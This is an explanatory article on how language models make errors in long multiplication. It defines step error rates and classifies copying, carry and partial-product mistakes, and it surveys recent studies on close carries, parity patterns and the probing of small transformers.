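# Per-step error rates and error compounding in language-model long multiplication

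## Long multiplication as a sequence of small steps

Long multiplication, the schoolbook method for multiplying large whole numbers, breaks the problem into operations small enough to do from memory: multiplying two digits, carrying the tens, adding up a column, and copying a number to where it is needed next. A large language model can follow the same method by writing out its working as text. Even if it gets nearly every operation right, its product may be wrong, because one error usually carries through to the final answer. Longer numbers take more operations, so there are more chances for an error.

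A step here means one elementary operation: a single-digit product, a column addition with its carry, or the copying of a number. The step error rate is the chance that a step is wrong when all its inputs are right. Multiplication is convenient for measuring this rate because a short program can check every intermediate number a model writes, and an experimenter can make the calculation longer or shorter by changing the length of the operands (the two numbers to multiply).

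### A worked product

To compute 1234 × 5678, long multiplication multiplies 1234 by each digit of 5678, starting from the right. Each multiplication gives one row, called a partial product. For the digit 8, the first operation is 4 × 8 = 32, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 3. The next is 3 × 8 = 24, and adding the carry makes 27, which gives the digit 7 and a carry of 2. The other digits work the same way.

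| Digit of 5678 | Digit products, each with the carry from the one before | Row | Row after its shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4×8 = 32; 3×8 + 3 = 27; 2×8 + 2 = 18; 1×8 + 1 = 9 | 9872 | 9,872 |
| 7 | 4×7 = 28; 3×7 + 2 = 23; 2×7 + 2 = 16; 1×7 + 1 = 8 | 8638 | 86,380 |
| 6 | 4×6 = 24; 3×6 + 2 = 20; 2×6 + 2 = 14; 1×6 + 1 = 7 | 7404 | 740,400 |
| 5 | 4×5 = 20; 3×5 + 2 = 17; 2×5 + 1 = 11; 1×5 + 1 = 6 | 6170 | 6,170,000 |

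The shift is there because the 7 in 5678 stands for 70, the 6 for 600 and the 5 for 5,000, so their rows move one, two and three places to the left. Adding the rows one at a time gives a running sum:

```
  9,872 +    86,380 =    96,252
 96,252 +   740,400 =   836,652
836,652 + 6,170,000 = 7,006,652
```

In the last addition, the four columns on the right give 2, 5, 6 and 6 unchanged. The next column is 3 + 7 = 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The column after that is 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, which also gives 0 and a carry of 1, and the final column is 6 + 1 = 7.

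Multiplying 1234 by 5678 takes 16 single-digit products, one for each pairing of a digit of 1234 with a digit of 5678, and 12 of them include a carry from the previous product. The three additions span five, six and seven columns, for a total of 18 column additions. In six of these, the new row has only a padding zero, so the result is the digit above it. There are also nine copies: two operands from the question, four rows into the sums, two running sums into the next addition, and the last sum onto the answer line.

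None of the steps in long multiplication is hard. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) shows this with a network of only 321 parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, of which large language models have billions). Using a layout that puts interacting digits next to each other, the network multiplied numbers up to 683 times as long as those in its training without error.

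### Counting the steps

For two numbers of n digits each, every digit of one meets every digit of the other, so there are n² single-digit products. They form n rows, which take n − 1 additions, and each addition has about n columns where the new row contributes a digit. That makes roughly n² column additions as well. A round count for the whole calculation is therefore

N = 2n²

which gives 32 for the example above. The literal count of products and column additions is 34, or 28 without the six padding columns. Doubling the length of the operands quadruples N: eight digits take 128 steps and twenty digits take 800. Addition is much cheaper, since the sum of two n-digit numbers needs only n column additions.

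The factor of 2 is a fairly arbitrary convention. In N, a digit product and the carry added to it count as one step, and copies are left out. There are only 2n + 1 copies if copying a whole number is one step, but they would outnumber all the other steps if copying each digit were a step. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) divides the method more finely, with separate training for multiplying two digits, adding the carry, and attaching a digit to the left of the number so far. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) has a small network carry out the written method one step at a time, and counts 56 steps for 74,829 × 6,153. That calculation has 20 digit products, so the round count of two steps per digit product would give 40.

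The choice of what counts as a step changes both N and the step error rate. If a model makes one slip in ten calculations of that size, the same model has a step error rate of 1 in 400 on the coarser count and 1 in 560 on the finer one. A step error rate therefore means little without the definition of a step used to calculate it.

N also doesn't account for zeros in the operands, which reduce the work. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) accounts for them with arithmetic load, the total number of digits in both operands times the number of those digits that are not zero. For two n-digit numbers without zeros, the load is 2n × 2n, or twice N, so 1234 × 5678 has a load of 64.

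Models don't have to use the schoolbook method. Balter and colleagues found that two of Alibaba's Qwen models assigned higher probability to opening lines that split a factor by place value, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36, than to lines that began a column multiplication. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test of dozens of models, one OpenAI model rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 to make its task easier. So N measures the size of the job by one standard method, and a particular model may have written different steps.

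### Tokens, written working and training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?* that one token in Meta's Llama 3 holds up to three digits, whereas the Qwen models give each digit its own token. With three-digit tokens, 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and 5678 becomes 567 and 8, so the token boundaries do not line up with the columns used in written multiplication.

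The model produces its tokens one at a time, and each new token can draw on all the text before it. With written working, also called a chain of thought or scratchpad, the model writes out the rows and running sums before the answer, so later steps can use them. In an answer-only test, the model must give the product without this working. It has to begin with the leading digit, even though that digit can depend on carries from the columns to its right. In 7,006,652, the leading digit is 7 only because a carry passed through the two columns beside it. Without that carry, it would be 6. The network has to work out these carries internally before it produces the first digit.

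The effect of written working is clearest when a single model is tested with different amounts of it. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to solve 500 multiplications without using tools. The operands had up to 15 significant digits and included decimals. At the maximal reasoning setting, GPT-5 averaged 8,749 tokens per problem and got 97.8% exactly right, compared with 21 tokens and 14.2% at the minimal setting.

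Research in this field often uses fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of one task. Reinforcement learning has the model make its own attempts, scores them, and adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Fine-tuning alone does not always work. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with two to twelve layers all stayed below 1% accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers after standard fine-tuning. Written working can make the task far easier to learn. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer (the network design behind language models) reached 100% accuracy after 13,000 training updates when it wrote out its working. The study's main experiments left out the working because the aim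 was to find the calculation inside the network.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Step accuracy is one minus the step error rate. Digit accuracy is the share of digits in the final answer that are right. Whole-answer accuracy is the share of problems in which every digit of the answer is right. Most people mean this last measure when they ask whether a model can multiply.

Step accuracy, digit accuracy and whole-answer accuracy can differ widely on the same problem. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reports a case in which Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 in the schoolbook layout. It got both rows right, 558 and 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. Counting four digit products and four column additions, seven of the eight steps were right (88%), as were three of the four digits in the answer (75%), but the whole answer scores zero. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote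 4898 for the same problem. Error rates can't be estimated from this single example.

Digit accuracy is a poor substitute for step accuracy, because one slip can change several digits. If a model drops the carry from the 3 + 7 column in the last addition of 1234 × 5678, it gets 6,906,652 instead of 7,006,652, so one mistake produces two wrong digits. But answer-only tests have no visible steps to check. Bolton and colleagues ran such a test with five small models on 16,991 products, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. Whole-answer accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 60.8%. One of the models, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% of the answers right but close to 80% of the tens digits. Its wrong answers missed the true product by only 1.1% on average.

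The scoring rule matters because of near misses like these. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) accepts any answer within 0.5% of the true value, so an answer to 1234 × 5678 could be wrong by 35,000 and still pass. Its scores therefore don't measure whole-answer accuracy and may well overstate the models' accuracy.

### How well current models multiply

All seven models that Patil and colleagues tested failed on 15-digit operands, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step solutions. These were older or smaller models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Patil and colleagues attribute the failures to the 225 digit pairs in such a product, which they call "far beyond any model's capacity". By the end of that year, this was no longer true of every model.

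In Mohsenvand's comparison, dated 31 October 2026, ten language models attempted products of 2- to 20-digit numbers and sums of 10 to 1,000 digits, with 20 problems per length. Every model had the same prompt and a limit of 32,768 output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got every product right. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers involves 400 pairs of digits, and N is 800. But with only 20 problems per length, a model that failed one in ten of these multiplications would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time.

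Five weaker open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) solved fewer problems, between 149 and 199 of the 220. They failed mostly because they ran out of tokens on long sums and long products. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved 23 problems without written working and 3 with it, so written working helps only models that can keep it in order.

Results from earlier in 2026 are less even, and the amount of working probably explains much of the difference. In tests by Balter and colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 50% at a load of about 69. Their fitted curve puts it near 68% for two four-digit numbers without zeros and below 1% for two five-digit ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to fall only around 360, roughly the load for two ten-digit numbers, but it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models. In the June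 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 tries right, with five tries on each of seven products, including 1,234 × 5,678 and going up to nine digits by nine. According to the same page, no model solved the nine-digit product in May 2025, but the comparison is shaky because the scoring program had rounded the correct answer in that run and nobody reran the older models.

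We also cannot be certain that the proprietary models did all of this without a calculator. Kreitner and colleagues forbade tools in the prompt, but they raise the same doubt about their own results and treat the scores of such models as upper bounds.

In Mohsenvand's comparison, the three strongest models made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. A 1,000-digit sum takes 1,000 steps, more than the 800 in a 20-digit product. A 300-digit sum takes only 300, yet there were errors on sums of that length and none on the products. Chance may account for part of this, since there were only 20 problems per length, but the result suggests that the number of steps is not the only source of difficulty. In a 300-digit sum, the model also has to copy very long numbers from the question and keep every digit in its column.

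## Copying, carry and partial-product mistakes in written working

A model that writes out a long multiplication can miscopy a number, mishandle a carry or get a digit product wrong. Counting how often each mistake happens requires definitions that don't overlap.

A copying mistake is a digit or number that the model restates wrongly, drops, swaps with another or puts in the wrong column. A carry mistake is a carry that the model leaves out, gives the wrong value or adds when there is none. A partial-product mistake is any other wrong value in a partial-product row, usually due to a wrong digit product such as 8 × 3 = 25.

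### One slip of each kind

Any one of these mistakes is enough to produce a wrong answer to 1234 × 5678, which equals 7,006,652. Suppose the model makes a copying mistake and rewrites 1234 as 1243 when it reaches the digit 6. It correctly multiplies 1243 × 6 to get 7458, but the row should be 7404. The 6 is in the hundreds place, so the difference of 54 adds 5,400 to the final answer, making it 7,012,052.

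In 1234 × 5678, the model makes a partial-product mistake if it takes 8 × 3 as 25 in the first row. Adding the carry of 3 then gives 28 instead of 27, and the row becomes 9882 instead of 9872. The final answer is 7,006,662, which is 10 too large.

The carry mistake happens while the model is adding the four rows, all of which are right. In 9872 + 86,380, the leftmost column has an 8 and a carry of 1, which makes 9. The model treats this as 10, so it writes 0, carries 1, and gets 106,252 instead of 96,252. Its final answer, 7,016,652, is too large by 10,000. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) uses this same slip as its illustration.

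| Line | Correct | Copying mistake | Partial-product mistake | Carry mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row for 8 | 9,872 | 9,872 | **9,882** | 9,872 |
| Row for 7, shifted | 86,380 | 86,380 | 86,380 | 86,380 |
| Row for 6, shifted | 740,400 | **745,800** | 740,400 | 740,400 |
| Row for 5, shifted | 6,170,000 | 6,170,000 | 6,170,000 | 6,170,000 |
| First sum | 96,252 | 96,252 | 96,262 | **106,252** |
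| Second sum | 836,652 | 842,052 | 836,662 | 846,652 |
| Answer | 7,006,652 | 7,012,052 | 7,006,662 | 7,016,652 |

Bold marks the first wrong line in each column. The later wrong numbers are inherited errors, where the model did correct arithmetic on a wrong input. Counting them as new mistakes would overstate its per-step error rate.

### Close carries

The column where the model treated a sum of 9 as 10 is a close carry, meaning a column whose sum, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. An error of one in such a column can change whether there is a carry, whereas in a column that sums to 15 it changes only the digit written.

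In 9872 + 86,380, the columns add up to 2, 15, 12, 16 and 9 from right to left, including carries, so only the last is close to the carry threshold of 10. Two columns in the final addition add up to exactly 10, which brings the total for 1234 × 5678 to three close carries in 18 column additions. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, put the share of close carries at about 20% of columns for random numbers.

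Bie and colleagues asked a range of models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. They compared each answer with the correct one from left to right and stopped at the first wrong digit. They counted a close-carry mistake if that digit was too large by 1 and the column to its right should have come to 9, or if it was too small by 1 and that column should have come to 10. The slip above fits this rule. The correct sum, padded with a zero, is 096,252, so the first digit of 106,252 is too large by 1, and the column to its right should come to 9.

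Close carries were by far the most common carry mistake and made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors. Across all the models, 9,347 wrong answers fit only the close-carry pattern, and 8,081 fit only a misalignment of the two operands. The models did these sums without written working, and newer models have since replaced them, so the proportions may be quite different in written multiplication today.

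### Finding and classifying the first mistake

Someone checking a model's working can classify its first mistake in four steps.

1. Go through the working in order and find the first line that is wrong, either in its result or in the numbers it starts from.
2. Compare the inputs on that line with their source, which is the question or an earlier line. If an input has changed, this is a copying mistake, even if the arithmetic on the line is right.
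3. If the inputs are right, redo the operation. Look for an added, missing or wrong-sized carry that would produce the model's number. If there is one, this is a carry mistake. If there is none and the line is a row, it is a partial-product mistake.
4. Put anything left over in a separate class.

Checking a step starts with its inputs because the same wrong total can have different causes. If a partial-product row reads 86,380, the line 9872 + 96,380 = 106,252 adds correctly but miscopies the 8 as a 9. The line 9872 + 86,380 = 106,252 copies the row correctly but contains a carry error. If the working shows only the total, either mistake could have produced it.

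Comparing the working with a stored list of the schoolbook rows doesn't always work, because a model may split a factor by place value instead. The checker has to test each line separately as an equation and trace its inputs back to their source.

The leftover class is needed because a column can go wrong without any carry. In the example from the discussion of accuracy above, Qwen3-8B wrote 558 + 4340 = 4858, although no column in that sum produces a carry. The tens column should have been 5 + 4 = 9, but the model wrote 5. It may have repeated the tens digit of 558 or added wrongly, and the line doesn't show which.

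Studies commonly classify only the first mistake, as Wu and colleagues do, and as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*. This avoids counting inherited errors but overrepresents mistakes that happen early. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting at least one row wrong and, independently, a 50% chance of later getting at least one addition wrong. In 100 products, about 50 will have a row mistake first and only about 25 will have an addition mistake first, even though the two are equally likely.

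To get a step error rate, the checker has to divide the number of mistakes of each kind by the number of steps where that kind could have occurred. A kind's share of first mistakes is therefore not its error rate. Counting steps after the first mistake also helps, as long as their own inputs are right. For example, if the row for 8 is wrong, the rows for 7, 6 and 5 can still be good tests of the model.

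### Borderline cases

A shifted row, which is the same mistake as a lost padding zero, counts as a copying mistake. If the model enters the row for 6 as 74,040 instead of 740,400, the digits 7404 are right but in the wrong columns, and the final answer comes out as 6,340,292. Losing a zero from inside a number is also a copying mistake, as when the model has 7,006,652 in its last sum but writes 706,652 on the answer line.

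In 1234 × 5078, the row for 0 contains only zeros, so the model can leave it out without making a mistake, provided it still shifts the row for 5 by three places.

Carries also occur inside the rows. If the model forgets the 3 carried from 4 × 8 = 32, its first row becomes 9842. This is a carry mistake because mistakes are classed by the operation that failed, not by where it failed. The model can also carry the wrong amount, since a carry in a row can be anything from 0 to 8, compared with only 0 or 1 when adding two numbers.

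A model often writes a whole row as one line, such as 1234 × 8 = 9882. This error could come from taking 8 × 3 as 25 or from carrying 4 instead of 3 into that product, since both give 28. The partial-product mistake in the table above can therefore be identified only if the model writes out its digit products. Otherwise, the error should be recorded as a wrong row of unknown cause.

The model may also skip a row. If it works out 86,380 but leaves it out of the sum, it has dropped a number, which is a copying mistake. If it never multiplies by 7, it has dropped a digit of 5678. That also fits the definition of a copying mistake, but it omits four digit products and an addition, so it makes sense to report such cases separately. Either mistake gives 6,920,272. Balter and colleagues included problems of this sort in their tests, which they call missing-term traps, to see whether a model drops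 a partial product it needs.

### What small models get wrong

Wu and colleagues wanted to train models to correct their own mistakes, so they needed realistic mistakes to insert into correct working. They fine-tuned small models on correct working for products of two random four-digit numbers. They then read through the errors made by two of these models, a Qwen2.5 and a Gemma 2, and wrote a program that makes six types of error. The table gives the probability of each type when the program puts an error in a line, with an example for a line that should read 96,252.

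| Error type | Example | In an addition | In a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close carry: a column sum of 9 becomes 10, or 10 becomes 9 | 106,252 | 50% | 0% |
| Result changes by up to 10 | 96,259 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Result changes by up to 100 | 96,185 | 2.5% | 5% |
| One digit becomes any other digit | 96,852 | 12.5% | 25% |
| One digit changes by at most 2 | 96,232 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Two adjacent digits become random digits | 91,752 | 20% | 40% |

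Wu and colleagues chose these percentages by trying different settings and keeping those that gave the best final accuracy for the Gemma 2 model, which they held out from the main experiment. The percentages are therefore not counts of observed errors. Carries within rows may also have gone wrong despite the 0% figure, because their models write each row as a single line, where a bad carry would look like a changed digit.

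The error types also leave out copying mistakes. Wu and colleagues checked only whether each multiplication or addition was correct, so a line such as 1243 × 6 = 7458 would presumably have passed even if 1243 had been miscopied.

They compared the program's errors with real ones. They took 100 pieces of working that contained a calculation error from each of three fine-tuned models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B), cut each one off just before the first wrong step, and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of that step. The model's exact error appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2. With that many attempts, the program would produce almost any change to one or two adjacent digits, so the high match rates mainly show that the real errors were small and local.

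In the same comparison, the program gave the model's exact error a probability of more than 15% in about 70% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 30% for Gemma 3. Normally only the close-carry type can reach that level, because the other types spread their probability over so many numbers that any one of them gets a few percent at most. If the program works as the table describes, at least about 70 of Qwen2.5's 100 first errors were close carries in an addition, compared with about 30 of Gemma 3's. Wu and colleagues don't report this count. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model got 92% of its products right, so its figure describes the remaining errors of a model that is already fairly good at the task.

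Addition was also the weak point in a much smaller network. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained transformers with about 10.6 million parameters, not counting those that handle the vocabulary. The written working split both operands by place value, so 983 × 43 became (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3). In one example, the model got all six products right (36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9), but when it had to add them in a single step, it wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

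This mistake is hard to put in any of the three classes. The line combines five ordinary additions without showing any of the running sums. A carry can't fully explain the mistake, because even the last digit is wrong, and the only nonzero digit in that column is the 9. At the same stage of training, the model got 93% of sums of two numbers with up to three digits right, but only 11% of products. Kasliwal read through other examples and concluded that the final sum was the main point of failure, but gives no count. Kasliwal suggests adding the terms two at a time as a remedy, but did not test it.

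### Evidence on copying mistakes

Li and colleagues pay more attention to copying. They tested four open-weight models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on multiplying a three-digit number by a number with two to six digits. The models followed worked examples in the prompt, which kept the layout consistent. They distinguish nine types of error and illustrate them with 326 × 3589.

Five of the nine error types are copying mistakes as defined here. The model may restate 326 as another number, skip the 8 in 3589, multiply by a miscopied digit, shift a row by the wrong number of places, or write 2934 as 2984 when it enters a row in the sum. Two other types are a wrong value in a row and a wrong result in an addition. In the example given for the addition error, 29,014 + 163,000 = 182,014, the model loses the carry from 9 + 3 = 12, which is a carry mistake but not a close carry. The last two types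 are too few rows and too many rows.

Li and colleagues studied seven tasks and found that one or two types of error accounted for most of the errors on each. For Qwen2.5-7B, these main types also explained most of the fall in accuracy as the multiplications became longer, while the other types stayed roughly level. Li and colleagues illustrate their analysis of the main types in multiplication with errors in picking out the next digit of the second operand, which suggests that copying is a major source of error there. In another task, the model had to track a coin as 50 people each flipped it or left it alone. Copying was clearly the major source of error in that case, with 78.6% of errors coming from recalling the wrong name.

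This seems to differ from the results of Wu and colleagues, whose best model made mostly carry mistakes. Their check would have missed most copying mistakes, so the two studies don't necessarily disagree. Fine-tuning on thousands of problems in one fixed layout may also make copying more reliable than a few examples in a prompt can.

Direct measurements of copying come mostly from other tasks. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports miscopied numbers in 4 of 100 randomly chosen responses by Qwen 2.5 7B to school word problems with enlarged numbers. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. This is the error rate per response, not per number copied. If each response restated ten numbers, the model would be miscopying about 1 number in 250.

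*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) counts copying and arithmetic errors separately in probability problems, before and after reinforcement learning. Copying errors generally fell with training, but arithmetic errors fell only a little. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors. The first author checked 30 of its labels for each kind of error and agreed with 25 for copying and 23 for arithmetic, so the classifier is too inaccurate to measure a copying error rate of a few percent.

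Copying errors probably also become more likely with length. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested models on copying numeric data into program code and found that they often copied small amounts correctly, but that perfect copies became rare beyond a certain length. The paper attributes this to a small chance of error at each point, which adds up. A model multiplying 20-digit numbers has much less to copy at a time, but it has to copy long rows and running sums repeatedly.

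Copying mistakes are hard to count partly because ordinary working shows only the result of a copy. An older format avoids this problem. Recchia (2021), in *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, trained a small GPT-Neo model to do long division on a grid. The working recorded the position of every digit the model wrote and included a separate entry each time the model looked back at a digit, so a program could check every one of those entries against the grid. After training on 200 worked examples, the model got more than 80% of remainders right. The same layout would work for multiplication, although it would make the working far longer.

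No published study appears to count the copying, carry and partial-product mistakes in frontier models' written multiplications. Mohsenvand's comparison can't provide a count, because the three strongest models made no errors on products of up to 20 digits. Counting these mistakes would require longer operands or many more problems, along with access to the full working.

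## What a wrong final answer reveals about the step that failed

Many tests of multiplication record only the final answer, so finding the step that failed means working backwards from it. For 1234 × 5678, the slip in 8 × 3 gave 7,006,662 and the close-carry slip gave 7,016,652. Each answer has one wrong digit, which is too large by 1. Neither number shows whether the model went wrong in a multiplication or an addition, and each could have come from any of the three kinds of mistake:

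| Wrong answer | Partial-product mistake | Carry mistake | Copying mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,006,662 | 8 × 3 taken as 25 | 4 carried instead of 3 from 8 × 4 = 32 | 9,872 copied as 9,882 |
| 7,016,652 | 5 × 3 taken as 16 | a column sum of 9 treated as 10 | 86,380 copied as 96,380 |

The size of an error sometimes shows which step failed. The answer 6,920,272 is too small by 86,380, which is exactly the partial product for the digit 7, so the model probably left it out. Most wrong answers are harder to diagnose. Balter and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to favor one multiplication method at a time. This made the smaller model miss 113 problems it had previously got right, and the larger model 117. Only 12 and 8 of these errors, respectively, matched a missing partial product, and none matched a dropped carry. About nine in ten had no identified cause.

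Written working narrows down which step failed. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* shows Qwen3-8B answering 4858 for 62 × 79 with correct rows in its working. Those rows rule out the possibility that it took 9 × 6 as 50 instead of 54, which would have given the same final answer.

Without the working, it is hard to tell what caused a single wrong answer, but thousands of wrong answers may share a pattern. Looking for such patterns has worked fairly well for addition.

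### Carry potential and errors in addition

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers at a time, for 10,000 sums, and write only the answer. The model therefore needs the carry into each column before it has written the columns that produce it. Wen and colleagues describe how close this carry is to changing with a quantity they call the carry potential:

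carry potential = S₁/10 + S₂/100 + S₃/1000 + …

A column's carry potential is S₁/10 + S₂/100 + …, where S₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, without any carry, S₂ is the same sum for the column after that, and so on. Rounding the carry potential down gives the true carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

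In their noisy quantisation model, the network estimates the carry potential with some random error and then rounds it down. If the error pushes the estimate past a whole number, the carry is wrong by one, and so is the digit. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the part of the carry potential after the decimal point. The chance of a wrong carry is then

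P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers a carry that is too small, and the second covers one that is too large.

The close carry in 9872 + 86,380 shows how this works. The sum is 96,252, so the carry potential for the next column to the left is 0.96252, just below 1. With σ = 0.05, the formula gives about a 23% chance of a carry that shouldn't be there. At a carry potential of 0.5, the chance is practically zero. (This is only an illustration, because σ varies with the task and the outermost digits behaved differently in the experiments.)

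For Qwen3-4B, error rates did rise sharply near whole numbers and were lowest halfway between them. The fitted curve had a σ of about 0.05 and an R² of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than a flat line at the average error rate. At the fifth digit from the left, which Wen and colleagues studied most closely, 657 of 705 errors (93%) were off by one. The noise grew quickly with the number of addends, and σ reached 0.25 with five.

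Wen and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the column sum and the carry potential from the network's internal activity. Computing each digit from the two readings gave 86.7% accuracy. Substituting the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while substituting the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. The carry was therefore the less reliable of the two, so in answer-only addition an off-by-one digit is good evidence of a carry mistake. Bie and colleagues add that some models seem to make close-carry errors independently of one another.

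### Why the account fails for multiplication

Bolton and colleagues tested whether noisy quantisation also explains errors in multiplication, since long multiplication ends with a series of additions. Their 16,991 problems included all 8,991 products up to two digits by two digits and random samples of larger ones. The prompt was little more than the two numbers and an equals sign. The five small open models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each model gave one fixed answer per problem.

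In a product, a column's sum is the total of the digit products that belong in it. For 99 × 99, the tens column has 81 + 81 = 162 and the units column has 81. The carry potential for the hundreds column is therefore 16.2 + 0.81 = 17.01, whereas in a sum of three numbers it is always below 3.

Bolton and colleagues fitted the noisy quantisation curve to Qwen3.5-2B's answers on all two-digit by two-digit products. The best fit had σ = 0.13 and an R² of −1.74, so its squared errors were 2.74 times those of a flat line. The wrong digits did not cluster where the carry potential was near a whole number. Bolton and colleagues think this is because errors in the partial products and in their sum are entangled, and because the carry potential varies over a much wider range.

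The two experiments also differ in what they count. Wen and colleagues stopped each answer at its first wrong digit and plotted only off-by-one errors. Bolton and colleagues scored the digits of the finished answers, so an earlier wrong digit may have influenced some later ones. The poor fit is good evidence that carry potential doesn't predict where this model's wrong digits fall, but it doesn't rule out carry mistakes.

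Products that involve carries were wrong more often than products without them. This is weak evidence that carrying caused the errors, because products without carries also tend to have small digits and zeros, as in 40 × 22, which make them easier in other ways.

### Wrong digits with the right parity

Bolton and colleagues found a different pattern in the tens column. Of the 3,542 tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B got wrong, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even). A randomly chosen wrong digit would match only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits have the right parity.

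An error of one always changes a digit's parity, so at most 7.3% of these wrong tens digits can be off by one. An answer like 7,006,662, where the tens digit should be 5, is therefore not typical of this model's mistakes, and a simple carry slip can't explain most of its errors in the tens column.

The effect is weaker in the units column, where 89.8% of wrong digits had the right parity, but the model's tendency to write even digits would produce 79.1% by itself. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most wrong digits had the wrong parity, and 64% and 85% of them respectively were off by one. The figures for these two columns are based on fewer errors, because only the larger products have digits there.

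The highest columns may have off-by-one digits because this model's wrong answers were close to the true product. They missed it by only 1.1% on average, and an answer that close will usually have its first digits right or off by one, however the model arrived at it. For example, a model that estimates 503,000 for a product of 498,000 gets the first digit wrong by one without making any carry mistake. This explanation is simpler than the one Bolton and colleagues suggest, which is that carry errors build up toward the left.

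The parity effect also varies a great deal between models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma are at chance level. Llama's three-digit tokens don't seem to be the reason, because the effect was still missing when Bolton and colleagues put spaces between the digits to give each its own token. Gemma already reads numbers one digit at a time. Low accuracy is probably not the whole explanation either, though Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may be too inaccurate to show the pattern. Gemma got 40% of two-digit by two-digit products right. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right, but 91% of its wrong hundreds digits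 in those products had the right parity.

A model can work out whether the tens digit of a product is odd or even without doing the whole multiplication, because this depends only on each operand's last digit and whether its tens digit is odd or even. For example, 47 and 36 leave remainders of 7 and 16 when divided by 20. The product of these remainders is 112, which itself leaves a remainder of 12, so the answer to 47 × 36 must end in 2 and have an odd tens digit, as 1692 does. A model could learn this shortcut and still have to guess which odd digit to write, although nobody has shown that Qwen does this.

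Another possible explanation is how a network represents digits. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined a two-layer transformer that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. Its internal states placed the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on another, parallel to the first. A small error in position around a pentagon would produce a wrong digit with the right parity.

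Neighboring digits on the pentagons differ by 4 or 6, as in 0, 4, 8, 2, 6, so if this explanation is right, errors of those sizes should be more common than errors of 2. Bolton and colleagues report only how often the difference was even. They did not examine the networks' internal activity but propose doing so in future work.

### A small transformer that misses by one

The network in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026) makes a different kind of mistake. The researchers trained transformers with 4.8 million parameters on a million products of numbers with up to four digits, without written working. With a space token between the digits, three training runs got 89%, 80% and 78% of products exactly right. The single run without spaces got 1%. The researchers suggest that each space helps by giving the network a position for working out the next digit without also having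 to represent the previous one.

The remaining errors were mostly in the thousands and ten-thousands digits and were almost always off by one. A good estimate of the product's size can't explain this, because these are the middle digits of an eight-digit answer. The researchers offer two explanations. The carry may be off by one, which shifts the digit by one. Or the carry may be right and the digit slightly misplaced. This network represents the digits on a circle in order of value, so a small error leads to a neighboring digit.

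The errors fit both explanations, and either could even turn a 9 into a 0. The researchers therefore looked at how the network handles carries. Just before it wrote the thousands digit, they replaced its internal state with the state from another product that had the same or nearly the same column sum but a different carry. In up to 84% of cases, the network then wrote the digit that the other carry would have given.

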